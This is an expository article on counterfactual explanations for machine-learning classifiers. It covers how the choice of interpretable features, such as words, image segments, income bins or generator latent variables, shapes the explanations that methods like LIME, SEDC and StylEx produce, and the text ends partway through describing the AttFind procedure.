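# How the choice of interpretable features shapes counterfactual explanations

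## Counterfactual explanations and the features they are stated in

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have changed a model's output. A model here is any program that turns data into a score or a category, such as one that rates loan applications or labels photographs. For example, a bank might refuse a loan to a woman who earns £30,000 a year and tell her that she would have got it if she earned £45,000. She then knows one fact on which the refusal depended. For many purposes, she does not need to know how the model works internally, which in a modern neural network can involve millions of parameters.

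Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave a version of that example and a formulation that later papers still restate. They define a counterfactual explanation as one that states that the model would have returned a different score if certain variables had taken certain other values and the rest had stayed the same. The statement describes only the model. They compare it to a description of a belief, such as that someone who trusts a colleague for being a Capricorn would stop on learning that the colleague's birthday is in June. This description is true of the belief whether or not astrology has any merit. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation of a refused loan does not need a theory of how income affects repayment.

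The change should also be small. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) note that a counterfactual is usually defined as the "closest" alternative input with a different outcome, and that methods differ in how they make closeness precise. Any measure of closeness depends on a list of features, so changing the list can change which input counts as closest.

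### Finding the nearest input with another output

Training a neural network means holding the data fixed and searching for weights that give small errors. Wachter and colleagues turn this round. They hold the weights fixed and search for data:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f_w(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original model input, the full set of numbers that describe the applicant, and $x'$ is a candidate replacement. $f_w$ is the trained model with weights $w$, and $y'$ is the output the person would like. The squared term measures how far the candidate's output is from that target, $d$ measures how far the candidate is from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing the target. Maximising over $\lambda$ makes the penalty for any miss arbitrarily large, so the search has to reach the target before it can reduce the distance. In practice, the search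 solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the output is close enough. It is run from several random starting points because it can get stuck in a local minimum, and the different end points can serve as alternative explanations.

For the distance they suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k\in F}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k=\mathrm{median}_{j\in P}\big(|X_{j,k}-\mathrm{median}_{l\in P}(X_{l,k})|\big)$$

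The sum runs over the features $k$ in the set $F$. Adding up absolute differences gives the Manhattan distance, and minimising it tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which is the median distance between each person's value and the feature's median, where $X_{j,k}$ is the value for person $j$ in the set $P$ of people in the data. If $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ for income is £8,000, an £8,000 rise adds one unit to the total distance. Dividing by $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ means that a change of a given size adds less to the total when the feature varies widely between people. Because $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is based on medians, a few extreme values do not distort the scale.

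The effect of this weighting is easy to see in a small experiment from the same paper. The authors trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs: race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and the score on the LSAT entrance exam. They then looked for the nearest change that would give each student an average prediction. For three of the five students the result left race alone:

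| GPA and LSAT on record | Nearest change, plain squared distance | Nearest change, weighted Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 and 39.0 | 1.5 and 38.4 | 3.1 and 34.0 |
| 3.7 and 48.0 | −1.6 and 45.9 | 3.7 and 32.4 |
| 2.7 and 18.3 | 8.4 and 20.6 | 2.7 and 34.9 |

The model placed the first two students above average, so their counterfactuals go down. No student has a GPA of −1.6 or 8.4. The plain distance produced these values because GPA spans a few points and the LSAT spans tens, so even an unrealistic change in GPA is numerically small. Race, which the data set codes as 0 or 1, came out as 0.3 or −1.0 until the authors restricted it to those two values. Even with three familiar features, the units and coding affected the counterfactuals.

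In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) write the search in a form that is easier to extend. They minimise a distance combined with a count of the features changed, while requiring the model's output to differ.

### When the model's own inputs cannot serve as the vocabulary

Students can understand the counterfactuals in the law-school example because they are stated in terms students already use, GPA and LSAT. By contrast, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, a red, green and blue value for each pixel, and none of them means anything alone. The nearest counterfactual would be a long list of slight changes in brightness.

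It would probably also be useless because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, their search is the same one researchers use to make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed in a way people find meaningless but that changes the model's output. They conclude that the result should be a *possible* world at least as much as a close one, and they do not recommend counterfactuals for images until someone can better characterise what real images look like. Eight years later, Sokol and colleagues still report that minimising distance alone often gives results closer to adversarial examples than to meaningful explanations.

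The usual remedy is to state the explanation in different features from the model's inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, draws this distinction for both text and images. A text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long vectors of numbers that stand for words, while the explanation uses the presence or absence of words. An image classifier may use pixels, while the explanation uses superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. If the photograph is divided into 50 superpixels, the explanation has 50 features, each covering about 1,000 pixels and 3,000 of the model's input numbers.

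This smaller set of human-meaningful features is the interpretable representation. Tabular data often doesn't need one because its columns already have names, but a shopper may still think of "high sugar content" more readily than of 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams. Sokol and Flach (2020) give this example in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*. They argue that the representation is more than a translation because it defines the question that the explanation answers, and that many methods simply use a default.

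### Encode, edit, decode, query

If a method explains a model using different features from the model's inputs, it has to convert between the two sets, which it does in four steps.

1. **Encode.** Turn the model input into interpretable features, $z = g(x)$.
2. **Edit.** Change some of those features, which gives $z'$.
3. **Decode.** Turn the edited features back into something the model can read, $h(z', x)$.
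4. **Query.** Run the model on the result and look at its output, $f(h(z', x))$.

For the photograph, $z$ is a row of 50 ones, one for each segment. Switching the seventh segment off changes the seventh entry to zero. The decoder $h$ then has to produce a complete picture of 150,528 numbers. It takes the original $x$ as well as $z'$ because the ones and zeros don't contain the picture. Sokol and Flach note that converting back requires a stored copy of the original, with the pixel values and positions of the segments, or the order of the words in a text. It also requires a replacement for the missing segment, because vision models do not accept images with holes.

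The search for a counterfactual now reads

$$\min_{z'}\; d(z, z') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(h(z', x)) = y'$$

Wachter and colleagues' formulation is the special case in which encoding and decoding change nothing, so $z = x$. Otherwise, distance in $z$ differs from distance in $x$. Switching off one segment is a single step in $z$ but changes some 3,000 numbers in $x$, so the nearest counterfactual in segments is very different from the nearest one in pixels.

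The decode and query steps have a precedent in methods that score the importance of features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, maps simplified features back to a model input and evaluates the model there. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) requires such a map to decode the unedited features to exactly the original input, and never to decode two different settings of the features to the same input. It also notes that the simplified model, which is the original model evaluated only through this map, contains much less information than the original. For example, 50 on/off segments have $2^{50}$ settings, or about $10^{15}$, and these decode to a tiny fraction of the images the classifier could take as input. A search over these settings cannot find any counterfactual outside that fraction.

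Notation in this literature is not uniform. SHAP's $h_x$ maps simplified features to model inputs, while *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) uses the same symbol for the opposite direction. *Latent SHAP* (2022) also uses it to map inputs to features, and deals with cases where one can compute readable features from an input but cannot rebuild an input from the features. It estimates importance from the statistical relation between the two. The lack of a decoder from features to inputs is more serious for counterfactuals, since there is then no direct way to test an edited feature on the model. One would have to search among model inputs and encode each candidate to find its features.

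The representation affects the result through both encoding and decoding. Encoding determines what an explanation can mention. If one image segment contains both a dog's legs and the snow under them, no edit can remove the snow and keep the legs, so the explanation cannot show that the classifier relied on snow, however heavily it did. The model is then tested on whatever input the decoder produces. If the decoder fills the dog's segment with grey, the model classifies a picture with a grey patch, and calling this "the picture without the dog" is an interpretation. Encoding also affects decoding when it maps many inputs to the same features. For example, if it adds up a month's payments into one total, the decoder has to choose among the sets of payments that give that total.

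### Validity, plausibility, actionability

A counterfactual has **validity** if the model gives the edited input the other output, that is, if $f(h(z', x)) = y'$. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) scores a method by the share of people for whom this holds. The definition concerns only the input being explained, so the same change may fail for another input. Amgoud and Cooper show this with a toy classifier that picks an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. For a friend who likes climbing, it picks the mountains on a mild day and the cinema on a freezing one, so "if it had been freezing" is a valid counterfactual for the mild day. It is not valid for a friend who likes skiing, because the classifier picks the mountains for that friend in freezing weather. "If it had been hot" is valid for everyone, since the classifier picks the beach on every hot day. Amgoud and Cooper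 call the first kind weak validity, which is all the formula above requires, and the second strong validity. They prove that no explainer can guarantee strong validity while always finding an answer made up only of new feature values.

**Plausibility** means that the edited input resembles cases that occur, but papers formally define this in different ways. *Fair Recourse for All* uses an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild ordinary data from a damaged copy, and treats a large rebuilding error as the sign of an outlier. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses a narrower definition, that the edited input should very probably belong among the inputs of the *target* class. An application could look ordinary among all applications and still look odd among the approved ones. Under either definition, plausibility should be checked on the decoded input, because a row of normal interpretable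 features can decode to a very strange picture.

A change is **actionable** if the person concerned could make it. Researchers usually enforce this by limiting the search for counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Training* sets the range of values a feature may take and whether it may change at all, while *Fair Recourse for All* lets users name the features they are willing to change. Sokol and colleagues give ethnicity as an example of a feature that stays fixed and age as one that changes in only one direction. They add that the changes must be compatible with one another.

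None of these properties requires the description of the change to be accurate. Suppose a decoder adds glasses to a portrait and also makes the face look ten years older. The new picture may be valid and plausible, but the description "with glasses" leaves out the change in age. A **credible counterfactual** is valid, plausible and accurately described by the named feature change. To serve as advice to a person, it must also be actionable.

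### Three uses, and the features each one needs

Wachter and colleagues name three things a person might want from an explanation: to understand why the model made its decision, to contest that decision, and to learn what to change to get a different one in future. The same set of features will not always serve all three.

Someone who wants to understand the model needs counterfactuals that include features nobody can change. In the law-school experiment, the nearest counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white along with their LSAT score, which exposed the model's dependence on race. A list restricted to actionable features would have hidden this dependence. The authors warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh,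 Dourish and colleagues, 2021) gives the milder example of a past loan default, which can explain a refusal but which the applicant can do nothing about.

To contest a decision, a person needs an explanation stated in features she can check against her own records. A lender may have tens of thousands of items on file about her, but if the counterfactual names recorded income, she knows to check that item against her payslips. A composite score for "financial stability" would give her nothing to check. Wachter and colleagues argue that assuming one variable can change while all others stay fixed does little harm here, because errors in a file are often independent of each other.

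That assumption is a less reliable guide to future conduct, since a higher income may come with a new career and the model may use both as inputs. The authors suggest computing such changes together. Singh and colleagues add that not everyone can change their income, and that even when a feature can be changed, naming it doesn't tell people what to do. They gave 54 online participants fifteen lending scenarios and three ways to complete each explanation. One was a bare counterfactual (such as an income above 42,000 dollars), one a general direction (such as reducing total debt), and one a specific action (such as paying off the car loan). Participants ranked the specific action first about half the time, the general direction 26 per cent of the time and the bare counterfactual 24 per cent. They were playing loan officers and the researchers had written the explanations by hand, so the result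 shows what people would rather tell a customer, which may differ from what helps the customer. Preferences also varied with the scenario and with whether the suggested step seemed feasible.

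## Words, image segments and number ranges as on/off features

The simplest interpretable representation marks each feature as 1 if it is present or 0 if it is removed, as in the photograph's row of 50 ones. Encoding is easy here, but decoding an edit requires choosing what replaces each removed feature, and that choice differs for text, images and tables.

Text is the easiest type of data to represent with on/off features. A program splits a sentence into tokens, which can be words, word stems or short phrases, and setting a token's feature to zero deletes that token. Text classifiers usually accept inputs of any length, so nothing has to replace the deleted text. The choice of tokens still matters. If a review contains "not good" and each word is a separate feature, an edit can delete "not" alone and turn a complaint into praise. Treating the phrase as one feature prevents this, because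 an edit can then only delete both words. Sokol and Flach suggest adding such phrases as features, because a list of single words loses whatever the model learns from word order and from which words appear together.

### How LIME uses the zeros and ones

LIME, the method from *Why Should I Trust You?*, uses this representation to score how important each feature is. It does not search for counterfactuals, but counterfactual methods for images have borrowed its segments. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out its default procedure. LIME first runs a segmentation algorithm called quickshift, which divides the image into superpixels, often about 100 of them. It then makes 1,000 altered copies of the image. For each copy it tosses a virtual coin for every superpixel, and either keeps the superpixel or paints it over with its own average colour. Written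 as a decoder, this is

$$h(z,x)_u = z_j\,x_u + (1-z_j)\,\bar{x}_u$$

for every pixel $u$ in superpixel $j$, where $\bar{x}_u$ is that superpixel's average colour. LIME runs the model on all the copies and fits a linear model to the outputs:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \pi_i \Big(f(h(z_i,x)) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2$$

The weight $\pi_i$ is larger for copies with fewer painted superpixels, and the default settings add a mild penalty on large coefficients. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the importance of superpixel $j$, and LIME usually highlights the five superpixels with the highest coefficients. This kind of simple model, fitted to approximate a complicated one near a single input, is called a surrogate.

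Garreau and Mardaoui work out what the coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. If all copies have equal weight, the result is

$$\beta_j = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)$$

which is twice the difference between the model's average output when superpixel $j$ is on and its average output overall. If the average colour of a superpixel looks much like the superpixel itself, painting it over changes little and the coefficient is close to zero, even if the model depends heavily on that part of the picture.

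The size of the segments also affects the coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui test LIME on a toy model that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of about 1. If the shape is spread over four, it survives whole in one in eight of the copies where a given piece is on and in none where that piece is off, so each piece gets 1/8. In general, each of $p$ pieces gets about $1/2^{p-1}$. The finer division makes every piece look unimportant, even though the model and the picture are the same.

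Even accurate coefficients would not provide a counterfactual. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) imagine a credit system that turns down an applicant, with annual income and loan amount as the two most important features. The applicant cannot tell from this whether changing one would be enough, whether she would have to change both, or whether even that would fail. Finding out requires testing whether different sets of changes alter the decision.

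### Searching for a small set to remove

David Martens and Foster Provost published a search of this kind in 2014 for programs that classify documents. It goes by the name SEDC, and it looks for a set of features $E$ with two properties. Removing all of $E$ from the input changes the class, and removing only part of it does not:

$$C(x \setminus E) \neq c, \qquad C(x \setminus E') = c \;\text{ for every } E' \subset E$$

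Here $C$ is the classifier and $c$ is the class it gave. The second condition makes the set irreducible, so the explanation contains no unnecessary features. An irreducible set need not be the smallest one. For example, removing one word might change the class, and removing two other words together might also change it, even if removing either one alone would not.

*Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to records of behaviour. In its running example, a model predicts people's gender from the films they have watched, with one on/off input per film, and classifies a user called Sam as male. The explanation is that the model would not have done so without "Die Hard", "Taxi Driver" and "Mission Impossible" in his record. Decoding is easy here because the model already takes zeros and ones as input. A zero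 is also an ordinary value, since most people have not watched most films. Using genres instead of individual films as features would change what the search could find, as a later section discusses.

Trying every combination guarantees the smallest answer but quickly becomes too slow. For one user with 34 films, of which six had to go, Ramon and colleagues needed almost two hours, and there are 1.3 million ways to choose six films from 34. For a user with 151 films, their program ran out of memory after the sets of four. SEDC takes a shortcut:

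1. Remove each feature alone and run the model each time. If the class changes, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the removal that lowered the score for the current class most, and try it together with each remaining feature.
3. If the class still does not change, go on from the best set that the search has not yet enlarged.

If the search never has to go back to an earlier set, finding six films among 34 takes 189 runs of the model.

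For linear models, SEDC always finds the smallest set, because the effect of each removal is independent of the others. This is not guaranteed for nonlinear models. Suppose that either of two films is enough for the model to predict "male". Removing only one changes nothing, so the first step doesn't show that removing both would matter. When no single removal changes the score, the algorithm picks a feature at random, and it may reach its limit before finding an explanation.

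Ramon and colleagues measured how often SEDC finds an explanation on 13 data sets. They compared it with two alternatives, LIME-C and SHAP-C, which remove features in order of their LIME or SHAP importance until the predicted class changes. Each explanation could use at most 30 features. With linear models, all three methods explained between 97 and 99 per cent of cases on average. With nonlinear models, SEDC explained 88 per cent, LIME-C 92 per cent and SHAP-C 89 per cent. The gap was widest on Facebook data, where SEDC explained 70 per cent of cases and LIME-C 93 per cent. When SEDC did find an explanation, its median length was between one and four features on every data set, although in one of them a person had more than 200 active features on average.

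*Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) applies the search to image segments. In one picture of an aircraft, SEDC finds a few segments whose removal changes the model's label from "warplane" to "wing". Image classifiers often choose among many classes, so Vermeire and Martens add a version, SEDC-T, in which the user names the class that the edited image should reach. For nonlinear models, the search is not guaranteed to find the smallest set, so their program tests every subset of the set it found and keeps the smallest one that still changes the class. This can shorten the explanation, but it cannot find a smaller set that includes other segments.

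All these searches only remove features, so they can show why a model put Sam in a category but not which additional film would have kept him out of it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that removal suits decisions that need evidence, such as flagging a payment as suspicious, because such a system does nothing by default when it has no evidence. Removal is much less useful to someone who received the default decision and wants to know what was missing.

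### What stands in for a missing segment

A vision model needs a value for every pixel, so a removed segment has to be filled with something, usually a single colour. LIME's default is the segment's own average colour. This fill hardly changes a patch of blurred background, which is almost one colour already. Neighbouring segments also have slightly different averages, so the outlines of objects remain visible even when every segment has been removed.

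Sokol and Flach describe a classifier that labels a photograph of a husky "Eskimo dog" with 83 per cent probability. When they fill every segment except one with average colours, the probability is still 77 per cent, but when they use black, it falls to 9 per cent. Only the decoder differs between the two cases. In a search like SEDC, the average-colour version would still count as an Eskimo dog, since the other classes share only the remaining 23 per cent. A user might conclude that the model needs almost nothing in the picture, when in fact the decoder has left most of the picture in place.

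To see how general this is, Sokol and Flach tested 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on Inception v3, a standard network. They divided each image into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments and covered between none and all of them, with 20 random patterns at each step. They tried eight fills: black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each segment, and the segment's average colour. For each fill, they measured the squared difference between the top class's probability before and after covering. The first seven fills gave very similar curves at every segment size. The average colour changed the model's output less, and the gap widened as the segments got smaller. Small segments tend to be nearly uniform, so their averages resemble them more closely. Sokol and Flach conclude that methods should not use average-colour filling.

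This is good evidence against average colours, but it does not establish that black is right. A larger change in the output could mean that the black patches removed more of the original information, or that they added something. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, report signs that grey patches can add something. Their classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.83 for a photograph of a freight car. A grey square over part of the car reduced this to 0.39, but greying out segments of the background, with the car still in view, reduced it to 0.003. The classifier can also misclassify a partly greyed photograph as a puzzle. Of 100,000 such images from LIME runs on 200 photographs, about a fifth were labelled as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a mushroom called hen-of-the-wood.

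A search for counterfactuals could easily return such a case. The statement "without this background, the model would not have labelled this image a freight car" would be valid, since the edited image gets another label, but it would not be credible, because the edited image is unlike any photograph and the statement leaves out the grey shapes that may have caused the change.

### Painting in a plausible background

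Agarwal and Nguyen's remedy is to let a generative model fill the gap. They use an inpainter, a network trained to complete a picture with a piece missing, so that removing a bird leaves sky or branches. To test it, they cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the gaps in four ways:

| Content of the bird's outline | Share that Inception v3 still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
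| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting hides the bird better than blurring it or filling it with grey, and the result looks like a photograph. Noise gives the lowest accuracy, but a bird-shaped patch of noise doesn't look natural. A fall in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a fill is good.

Agarwal and Nguyen moved a square patch across 1,000 images and recorded how much the predicted probability changed while the patch was outside the box around the object, where an edit ought to make no difference. The average change was 0.09 with a grey patch and 0.04 with an inpainted one, so much of the grey patch's effect seems to come from the grey itself.

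They also put the inpainter into LIME without changing the rest of the method. The error in locating the main object fell from 28.1 to 26.6 per cent. On the deletion test, which removes the most important pixels first and measures how fast the probability falls, the score improved from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet and from 0.192 to 0.158 on a collection of scenes. The two versions were about equal on another test, which checks whether the model still recognises the most important patch when shown that patch alone. LIME's results also varied less between runs with different random copies, though the original version was often steadier for birds and medium-sized objects. These gains are modest and concern importance scores. The deletion test also blanks out pixels in the old way, so its scores for the new fill depend partly on the unnatural images that the fill was meant to avoid.

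The inpainter can remove a bird from an image by continuing the surrounding branches. But when it has to keep the bird and replace everything else, it copies feathers and beaks into the background, because its training did not include that task. Testing whether a classifier relies on the background requires this second kind of edit. Even a successful fill is a guess at what was behind the object, so the counterfactual reflects the guessed content as much as the removal. The next section covers methods that edit the whole image through a generator instead of filling a hole in it.

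### Where the borders of the segments fall

Even with a perfect fill, we would still have to decide what counts as one segment. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, made an early comparison of ways to segment images, using microscope images of blood cells, some infected with malaria. They trained a network to detect the infection and selected 100 infected cells with a single visible sign of it, of which the network classified 85 correctly. For those 85, they compared the segment that LIME ranked highest with the area that a person had marked as relevant. They measured the match with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 means a perfect match.

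The average was 0.52 with quickshift, LIME's default. Adjusting quickshift's settings raised the average to 0.89. Of three other algorithms, Felzenszwalb reached 0.86, SLIC 0.96 and Compact-Watershed 0.98. The network was the same throughout, so the differences come from the segments.

These numbers are little help in choosing an algorithm, because Schallner and colleagues tuned the methods to maximise this measure. They expect Compact-Watershed to do worse where the relevant areas are large and uneven. The measure also scores how well an explanation matches a person's marking, which may not be what the model used. If the network had relied on a smear at the edge of the cell, a correct explanation would have scored badly.

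*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to that second question, because it uses images with a known shortcut. The images come from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letters and invoices. Many of the pages carry identification codes specific to a category, and earlier research had found that classifiers often rely on these codes instead of the rest of the page. Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on the collection and ran LIME on its results for invoices, budgets and forms, filling switched-off segments with black. They compared two superpixel algorithms with segments suited to documents: the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, regular grids, and combinations of the two.

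The table gives some of their results. Agreement is the rank correlation between repeated runs of LIME on the same page. Fit is the $R^2$ of LIME's linear model, the share of the variation in the network's output that it reproduces. Insertion starts from a masked page and restores segments, most important first, so a high score is good. Deletion starts from the full page and masks segments in the same order, so a low score is good.

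| Segments | Agreement | Fit | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and one background segment | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Text boxes do well on every measure. The 4 × 4 grid has the highest agreement even though its cells are not based on the text, which suggests that much of the stability comes from having few segments. With more segments, LIME must estimate more coefficients from the same number of altered copies, and text boxes combined with a fine grid are less stable than SLIC.

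Adding the background as a single feature cuts the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18, probably because it lets LIME turn all the paper around the text boxes black. When only the text boxes are features, that paper stays white. Some of the advantage of text boxes may therefore come from a decoder that disturbs the image less, and the study does not separate this effect from that of the better borders.

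The check on identification codes is more direct. LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important segment on 15 of 60 pages. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC put the code among its top five segments only 5 times, and on the other 10 the code's average rank was about 39. A SLIC segment often joins the small code to the blank paper around it, which dilutes the code's effect. The sample is small, and Telnoff and colleagues looked only at pages where text boxes had already found the code, so the figures do not show how often SLIC finds a code that text boxes miss. They do show that someone checking this network with SLIC, a common choice, could have missed a shortcut that text boxes reveal. A counterfactual search would have the same problem, because it can propose removing the code only if the code is a feature.

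### Number ranges in tables

Removing a value from a table requires a stand-in too, since a model that uses income as an input cannot run on a row without it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues substitute a default. Suppose a system flags a card payment because it took place abroad. Removing the location means replacing it with the country where the cardholder lives, and the default for the type of purchase is the type she buys most often. The decoder therefore returns a single definite value for each removed feature, and the cardholder can see that, according to the explanation, the same payment at home would have gone through.

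For numerical columns, LIME divides the values into ranges, or bins, by default at the quartiles, so that each bin holds a quarter of the data. The feature is 1 if a value is in the same bin as the value being explained and 0 otherwise. For the woman in the earlier example, who earns £30,000 and would have got her loan at £45,000, the bins might be below £25,000, £25,000 to £40,000, £40,000 to £50,000, and above £50,000. Her income is in the second bin, so her income feature is 1.

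Switching it to 0 means only that her income falls in another bin. As Sokol and Flach describe, the decoder then has to pick one of the other bins at random and draw a value from it, for example from a bell curve fitted to the training data in that bin. It might draw £20,000, £42,000 or £60,000, and only the last would get her the loan, so the same edit can be valid on one draw and invalid on the next. Images and text do not have this problem once the fill is fixed, because each row of zeros and ones then decodes to exactly one input.

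Keeping all four bins as separate values would help only partly. The decoder would be given the bin but would still have to select a number within it. The bin from £40,000 to £50,000 contains incomes on both sides of the bank's limit, so only some incomes in that range would change the bank's decision.

Sokol and Flach suggest that, instead of editing zeros and ones and decoding them into data, the program draw complete rows of ordinary data, run the model on them, and then record which bins they fall into. Every set of features then comes with an actual row and an actual output, so the program doesn't have to decode anything. However, it must take care to draw rows close to the one being explained, which happens automatically when it edits zeros and ones. The approach guarantees that a particular counterfactual row is valid, but not that the bin accurately describes what was needed.

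### Why a linear surrogate loses the decision boundary

LIME fits its linear model to these zeros and ones, and Sokol and Flach show that this discards most of the information in the bins. The first loss comes from the encoding. For the woman in the second income bin, the lowest and highest bins both become 0, so the linear model cannot distinguish them. If the model being explained refuses applicants in the two lower bins and approves those in the top one, the linear model treats the lowest bin, where applicants are refused as she is, the same as the highest, where they are approved.

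The second loss is in the fitting. Take two binned columns, income and debt, and let $w_{11}$ be the number of sampled rows that share both of her bins, $w_{10}$ the number that share only the income bin, and $w_{01}$ the number that share only the debt bin. In the simpler case where the linear model has no constant term, Sokol and Flach's solution for its two coefficients amounts to

$$\beta_1 + \frac{w_{11}}{w_{11}+w_{10}}\,\beta_2 = \bar{y}_1, \qquad \frac{w_{11}}{w_{11}+w_{01}}\,\beta_1 + \beta_2 = \bar{y}_2$$

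where $\bar{y}_1$ is the model's average output over all rows in her income bin and $\bar{y}_2$ the average over all rows in her debt bin. Nothing else enters. Rows that share neither bin have no effect, and it makes no difference where the program draws the borders between the other bins.

The number of sampled rows in each group affects the coefficients. Suppose the model's average score for refusal is 0.9 among rows that share both bins, 0.7 among those that share only income, and 0.45 among those that share only debt. With 4, 4 and 8 rows in these groups, the coefficients are 0.60 for income and 0.40 for debt. If the program draws 36 rows instead of 4 in the second group, the coefficients become 0.68 and 0.37, even though the bank's model and the bins are the same. Sokol and Flach point out that someone could use this effect to manipulate an explanation while following the method correctly.

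One proposed alternative to quartiles is a decision tree, which splits the data with a series of questions such as "is income at least £45,000?" It chooses the questions so that the rows in each final group have model outputs as similar as possible. The borders therefore tend to fall where the model's output changes, whereas quartiles depend only on how the incomes are distributed. The tree also keeps the groups separate, so it does not merge low incomes with high ones unless the model treats them alike.

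Sokol and Flach compared the two ways of dividing the data on four public data sets, two with categories to predict (wines and breast tumours) and two with numbers to predict (house prices and the progress of diabetes). Trees needed far fewer groups to reach the same uniformity. On house prices, a tree needed 80 groups to do better than the 441 that quartiles produced, and on diabetes it needed 224 to do better than 428. The test favours trees to some extent, because a tree's splits are chosen to make groups uniform and the experiment scored uniformity. The overall comparison also used the same data to build the groups and to score them, and the experiment used the true outcomes in place of a model's predictions. The results support the narrower claim that borders placed using the outcome need fewer groups to reach the same uniformity than borders placed without it.

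A tree can also suggest counterfactuals. The program finds a nearby group with the other outcome and identifies the questions whose answers would have to change, which gives a statement like "if your income had been at least £45,000". The threshold value then needs testing on the original model, because the tree is only a surrogate. Each question concerns a single column, so if the bank's limit depends on income and debt together, the tree can only approximate it in steps, and an applicant near the edge of a step may get the wrong threshold.

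## Editing images through a generator's latent variables

Removing segments from a photograph can show that a classifier depends on the area around the eyes, but not whether larger eyes would change its answer. Size, colour and expression cannot be removed like a patch of the image, so researchers alter them with a generative model, a network trained to produce new images that resemble a collection of real ones. The model builds each image from a list of numbers called latent variables, and changing one can add a smile to a face or spots to a leaf.

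An encoder $g$ turns the photograph into latent variables $z$, and the generator serves as the decoder $h$. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, write the search for a counterfactual in a form that amounts to

$$\min_{z'}\; L\big(f(h(z')),\,y'\big) + \lambda\, d(z, z')$$

The term $L$ is large when the classifier $f$ classifies the decoded image as something other than the target $y'$, $d$ measures how far the latent variables have moved, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The program moves $z'$ in small steps that lower the sum. The generator produces every candidate, so the search is much less likely to end in imperceptible noise than a search over pixels. A later section discusses how a realistic image can still mislead people about the model. This decoder doesn't receive the original photograph, so the result lacks any detail that the latent variables don't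 record.

### StylEx: training a generator around one classifier

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduces StylEx, a method built on StyleGAN2, which is a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks together, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real photographs. StyleGAN2 controls each image through many style coordinates, and earlier research found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible property. StylEx uses these coordinates as the features in its explanations.

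An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns from images alone, so its coordinates may leave out whatever matters to a particular classifier. Lang and colleagues bring the classifier into the training in two ways. The generator receives the classifier's output $f(x)$ along with the encoder's summary of the photograph $x$. The classifier then runs on the generator's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the training penalises any difference between the two outputs:

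$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big[f(\hat{x})\,\|\,f(x)\big]$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of class probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ rewards images that pass as real, $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ penalises visible differences between the photograph and its reconstruction, and $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ is a smoothness term that StyleGAN2 already had.

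Many coordinates will still be irrelevant to the classifier, so a procedure called AttFind ranks them. To find which coordinates would push the classifier towards "dog", AttFind starts with images that the classifier labels as something else, such as "cat".

1. Move each coordinate up and then down in every image, decode the result, and record how much the score for "dog" changes.
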